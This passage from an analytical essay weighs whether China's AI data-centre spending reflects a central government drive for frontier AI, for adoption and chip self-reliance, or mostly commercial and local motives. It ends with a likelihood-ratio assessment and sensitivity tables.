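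American companies are a useful comparison because they don't answer to Beijing. Tian and Wright put American data-centre investment at around $800 billion this year, so companies like these clearly build on an enormous scale without a signal from the Communist Party. Jefferies found that Chinese cloud companies' capex grew by 30 per cent over the last four quarters, against 76 per cent for their American peers. Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so they may want more than their spending suggests.

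One objection is that no large Chinese company is fully private in the Western sense. Beijing can ruin an internet company by regulation, so its managers might build data centres to look loyal. But they could show loyalty for much less money. Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was seeking a $20 billion loan, coordinated by Citigroup and JPMorgan, and attracted more than $30 billion from lenders. Banks lending to ByteDance must expect its business to repay them.

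Some of these companies want to reach the frontier for their own reasons. ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming told its AI staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up before 2029 or 2030, Yicai reported. On 5 December Zhu Wenjia, who works on training ByteDance's models, said that AGI was still in its opening stage and that shortcuts might keep a company from reaching the upper limit of intelligence (科创板日报's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026)). A giant training run at ByteDance would therefore be good evidence of the company's ambitions but not of Xi's.

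The telecom operators' spending is better evidence of the central government's intent, because the central government controls them and, as their main owner, shares in their losses. It would be better evidence still if the draft 2 trillion yuan plan went ahead, since that plan could give the operators the leading role (Tomás, 2026, *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*). But an operator that builds for a paying tenant makes no sacrifice, so an analyst would need to find data halls that the operators were ordered to build and expected to lose money on.

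### Evidence that separates the explanations

Spending totals don't show how much of the equipment is used to train frontier models and how much is used to answer users' questions. A few decisions by the central government are better evidence of what Beijing wants.

A large payment from the central budget would be strong evidence that Beijing cares about AI, but it would show the reason only if the money had a stated use. Funding for one lab's training runs would support the frontier explanation, while funding for factories' computing time would support the adoption explanation. The sovereign bonds in the draft plan would be the clearest case of central funding, but the financing was still unsettled in August.

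Existing state funds lean towards chips. The Big Fund's third phase, at 344 billion yuan, is nearly six times as large as the national AI fund. Tian and Wright expect state investment to stay focused on chips rather than frontier labs, even if it becomes more aggressive. This focus supports the self-reliance explanation only moderately, because frontier research also needs chips.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for capable, cheap models, took no outside money until 2026, when its first round raised about 50 billion yuan. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in roughly 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). That left about 15 billion for the national AI fund, JD.com, NetEase and any other investors, so the fund supplied less than a third of the round.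 *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) described a company holding on to control.

A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion. The investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. This investment is some of the best evidence for the frontier explanation because the money went to a model developer rather than a chip factory.

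The state funds' investment in DeepSeek is still only moderate evidence. They arrived after DeepSeek had succeeded, when private investors were eager to pay, so they may have wanted a profit or some influence over an important company. They may also have wanted to promote AI adoption, which DeepSeek's cheap models help. The reported invitation to the Big Fund to invest is weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone wanted the fund's money or approval, and China Money Network doesn't name the fund among the first-round investors.

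Liang has also said that DeepSeek "simply can't afford to train the largest models", as Stan reported. A founder who is raising money has reason to understate what his company can afford. But if central leaders badly wanted a Chinese lab to train the world's largest model, they could have paid for it with a fraction of what they have put into chips.

The industry ministry's plan for the sector, unlike the five-year plan, sets a numerical target for computing. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports the target as 9.8 million petaflops of AI computing by 2030, about 4.5 times the 2.185 million installed as of June 2026.

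The target is fairly easy to reach. Meeting it by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 40 per cent a year, and capacity grew by 177 per cent in the year to June. At that rate China would pass the target around the end of 2027. A government demanding an all-out race would probably have set a higher target. But the low figure doesn't prove that Chinese ministries want a slowdown, because they often set targets they expect to beat, as they did with ships.

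The ministry also plans clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips. These are mild evidence for the frontier explanation, because training a frontier model takes many chips working closely together, although a cluster that size can also be rented out in small pieces. The same plan includes separate computing capacity for running finished models in different industries, which is mild evidence for the adoption explanation.

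An order to pool the best chips in one programme would be strong evidence for the frontier explanation. Beijing has announced no such order, and so far the chips look scattered. ServerNews reports 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each, or at least 520,000 in all, enough for five of the planned giant clusters. Beijing could have given an order in secret, so the absence of a public one is only modest evidence against the frontier explanation.

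**Pressure to buy Chinese chips.** The central government has been willing to make Chinese companies worse off to favour domestic suppliers. Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but in May Beijing had not yet allowed companies to import it, Feng reported. Companies wanted the chip. ByteDance had planned a test order of 20,000, worth about $400 million, and EqualOcean's sources said ByteDance's 2026 capex could rise significantly if it could buy more without restrictions.

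This order overrides profit and probably delayed work at the frontier as well, so it is the strongest evidence for the self-reliance explanation. Two facts weaken that evidence. Tian and Wright report that H200 shipments began in August, so Beijing seems to have relented. ByteDance also had its own reason to buy more Chinese chips, since Washington could cut off the supply of H200s again.

### The race and its doubters

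Analysts who see a race for the AI frontier start from what China has said. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) cites China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) links Chinese data centres to military ambitions. Strider sells intelligence on such risks and SCSP exists to strengthen American competitiveness, so both have a stake in the subject. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission evidently took the race seriously when it proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI.

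Their best argument is that a government racing from behind would act much as China's does now. Because it lacked advanced chips, it would build a chip industry first. It would let private companies pay for the expensive models, and it would buy shares in the winners and prepare very large clusters to fill once it had enough chips. It would have little reason to announce its aim, since doing so might bring tighter export controls. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* summarises the work of a Chinese author named Cheng, who argues that China will win because the state controls finance and can build national computing networks quickly.

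Jones's complaint about grand-plan readings of the Belt and Road applies here too. If chip subsidies, open models and silence about AGI all count as signs of a patient race, hardly any evidence could count against that reading. Cheng is confident about what the Chinese system can do, but that doesn't show that Xi has chosen to use it this way.

Analysts on the other side look more at where state support goes. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that semiconductors receive the heaviest support and that "independent and controllable" AI has become a key objective. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) identifies China's advantages as a protected home market and huge production capacity, which would help it compete in every part of the AI industry. Triolo and Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, likewise stressed practical uses and control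 of critical technologies.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China is aiming for wide adoption of its AI. Most Chinese labs publish their models and charge much less than foreign competitors, so more people use them. That use helps the labs improve the models, which attracts still more users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A country that mainly wanted to keep a lead in the most capable AI would have a reason to keep its best models secret.

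Chinese AI labs usually decide for themselves whether to publish their models, and a lab that is behind may give its model away because few people would pay for it. Publication is therefore better evidence of commercial strategy than of the central government's intentions, although Beijing could have forbidden it.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Recorded Future says that the 2030 ambition covers wide adoption as well as the performance of individual models. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) notes that scholars have variously described the country's approach as frugal innovation, self-reliance and state-controlled diffusion. The centre's aims can also change, so an estimate of intent made in late 2026 may not hold in 2028. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that since 2017 policy has swung between growth and control as leaders' view of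 China's technological and economic position changed.

### A worked assessment

The local and commercial explanation makes two claims. The first, that local and business motives produce most of the spending, is very likely true. If the four internet companies account for 91 per cent of the total, business motives produce half of the total even if only 55 per cent of those companies' spending is commercially motivated. If they account for 52 per cent, nearly all of their spending has to be commercially motivated to reach half, but local governments and smaller companies would then be spending a lot for their own reasons.

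The other claim is that the centre gives only broad approval. This claim, the frontier explanation, and the adoption and self-reliance explanation are competing accounts of what central leaders want, so likelihood ratios can compare all three. The ranges below are based on judgement. Each ratio is relative to adoption and self-reliance, so a value below 1 favours adoption and self-reliance.

| Evidence | Frontier | Broad approval only |
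|---|---|---|
| Favouring Chinese chips at a cost | 0.25–0.7 | 0.1–0.3 |
| State funds in DeepSeek | 1.5–3 | 0.7–1.2 |
| The 2030 target and very large clusters | 0.8–1.6 | 0.6–1 |
| No order to pool the best chips | 0.5–0.9 | 1 |
| All four, using middle values | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The import delay, the chip fund and the draft plan's 80 per cent goal for domestic technology share the first row because they probably come from one policy. The row on pooling uses the earlier illustrative chances of an order to pool, 50 per cent under the frontier explanation and 5 per cent otherwise, so the likelihood ratio for seeing no order is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. The ratio would be closer to 1 if an order might be kept secret or if the government might prefer competing labs.

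The middle value of each range is the geometric mean of its two ends, which suits numbers that are multiplied together. If the three explanations start at one third each, the middle values give 56 per cent to adoption and self-reliance, 37 per cent to the frontier and 7 per cent to broad approval. When every judgement is set to the end of its range that least or most favours a given explanation, the frontier ranges from 10 to 74 per cent, and adoption and self-reliance from 23 to 84 per cent. Broad approval never exceeds 24 per cent, because a government that didn't much mind how companies pursued AI would be unlikely to have held up the chips they wanted.

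Changing one judgement at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change, with everything else in the middle | Frontier | Adoption and self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips, ratio 0.25 | 26% | 66% |
| Chinese chips, ratio 0.7 | 50% | 44% |
| DeepSeek, ratio 1.5 | 30% | 63% |
| DeepSeek, ratio 3 | 46% | 48% |
| Target and clusters, ratio 0.8 | 30% | 63% |
| Target and clusters, ratio 1.6 | 46% | 48% |
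| No pooling order, ratio 0.5 | 31% | 62% |
| No pooling order, ratio 0.9 | 45% | 49% |
| Starting at 60% for the frontier, 20% for each of the others | 64% | 32% |
| Starting at 20% for the frontier, 40% for each of the others | 23% | 69% |

Of the four judgements about evidence, only the one about chips can reverse the ranking of the explanations by itself, which happens when the ratio exceeds about 0.62. An analyst who thinks a frontier-seeking government would also have held up imports of Nvidia's chips, accepting a delay now for a secure supply later, will find the two main explanations about equally likely. An analyst who thinks such a government would have imported every good chip it could get will favour self-reliance by more than two to one.

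Starting opinions matter even more. An analyst who initially gives the frontier explanation a 60 per cent probability ends at 64 per cent, and one who starts at 20 per cent ends at 23. The frontier explanation gains mostly because broad approval fits the evidence poorly, not because it fits better than adoption and self-reliance do.

Knowing who received the H200s would improve the judgement about chips. If Beijing let the labs train on Nvidia's chips while telling telecom operators and government offices to use Huawei's, it would be protecting frontier work from its own self-reliance policy, and the ratio should rise. If it held the labs to the same rules as everyone else, the ratio should fall. A public order to pool the best chips for one training programme would be stronger evidence than either finding. With the same 50 and 5 per cent chances, it would raise the probability of the frontier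 explanation from 37 per cent to about 90.
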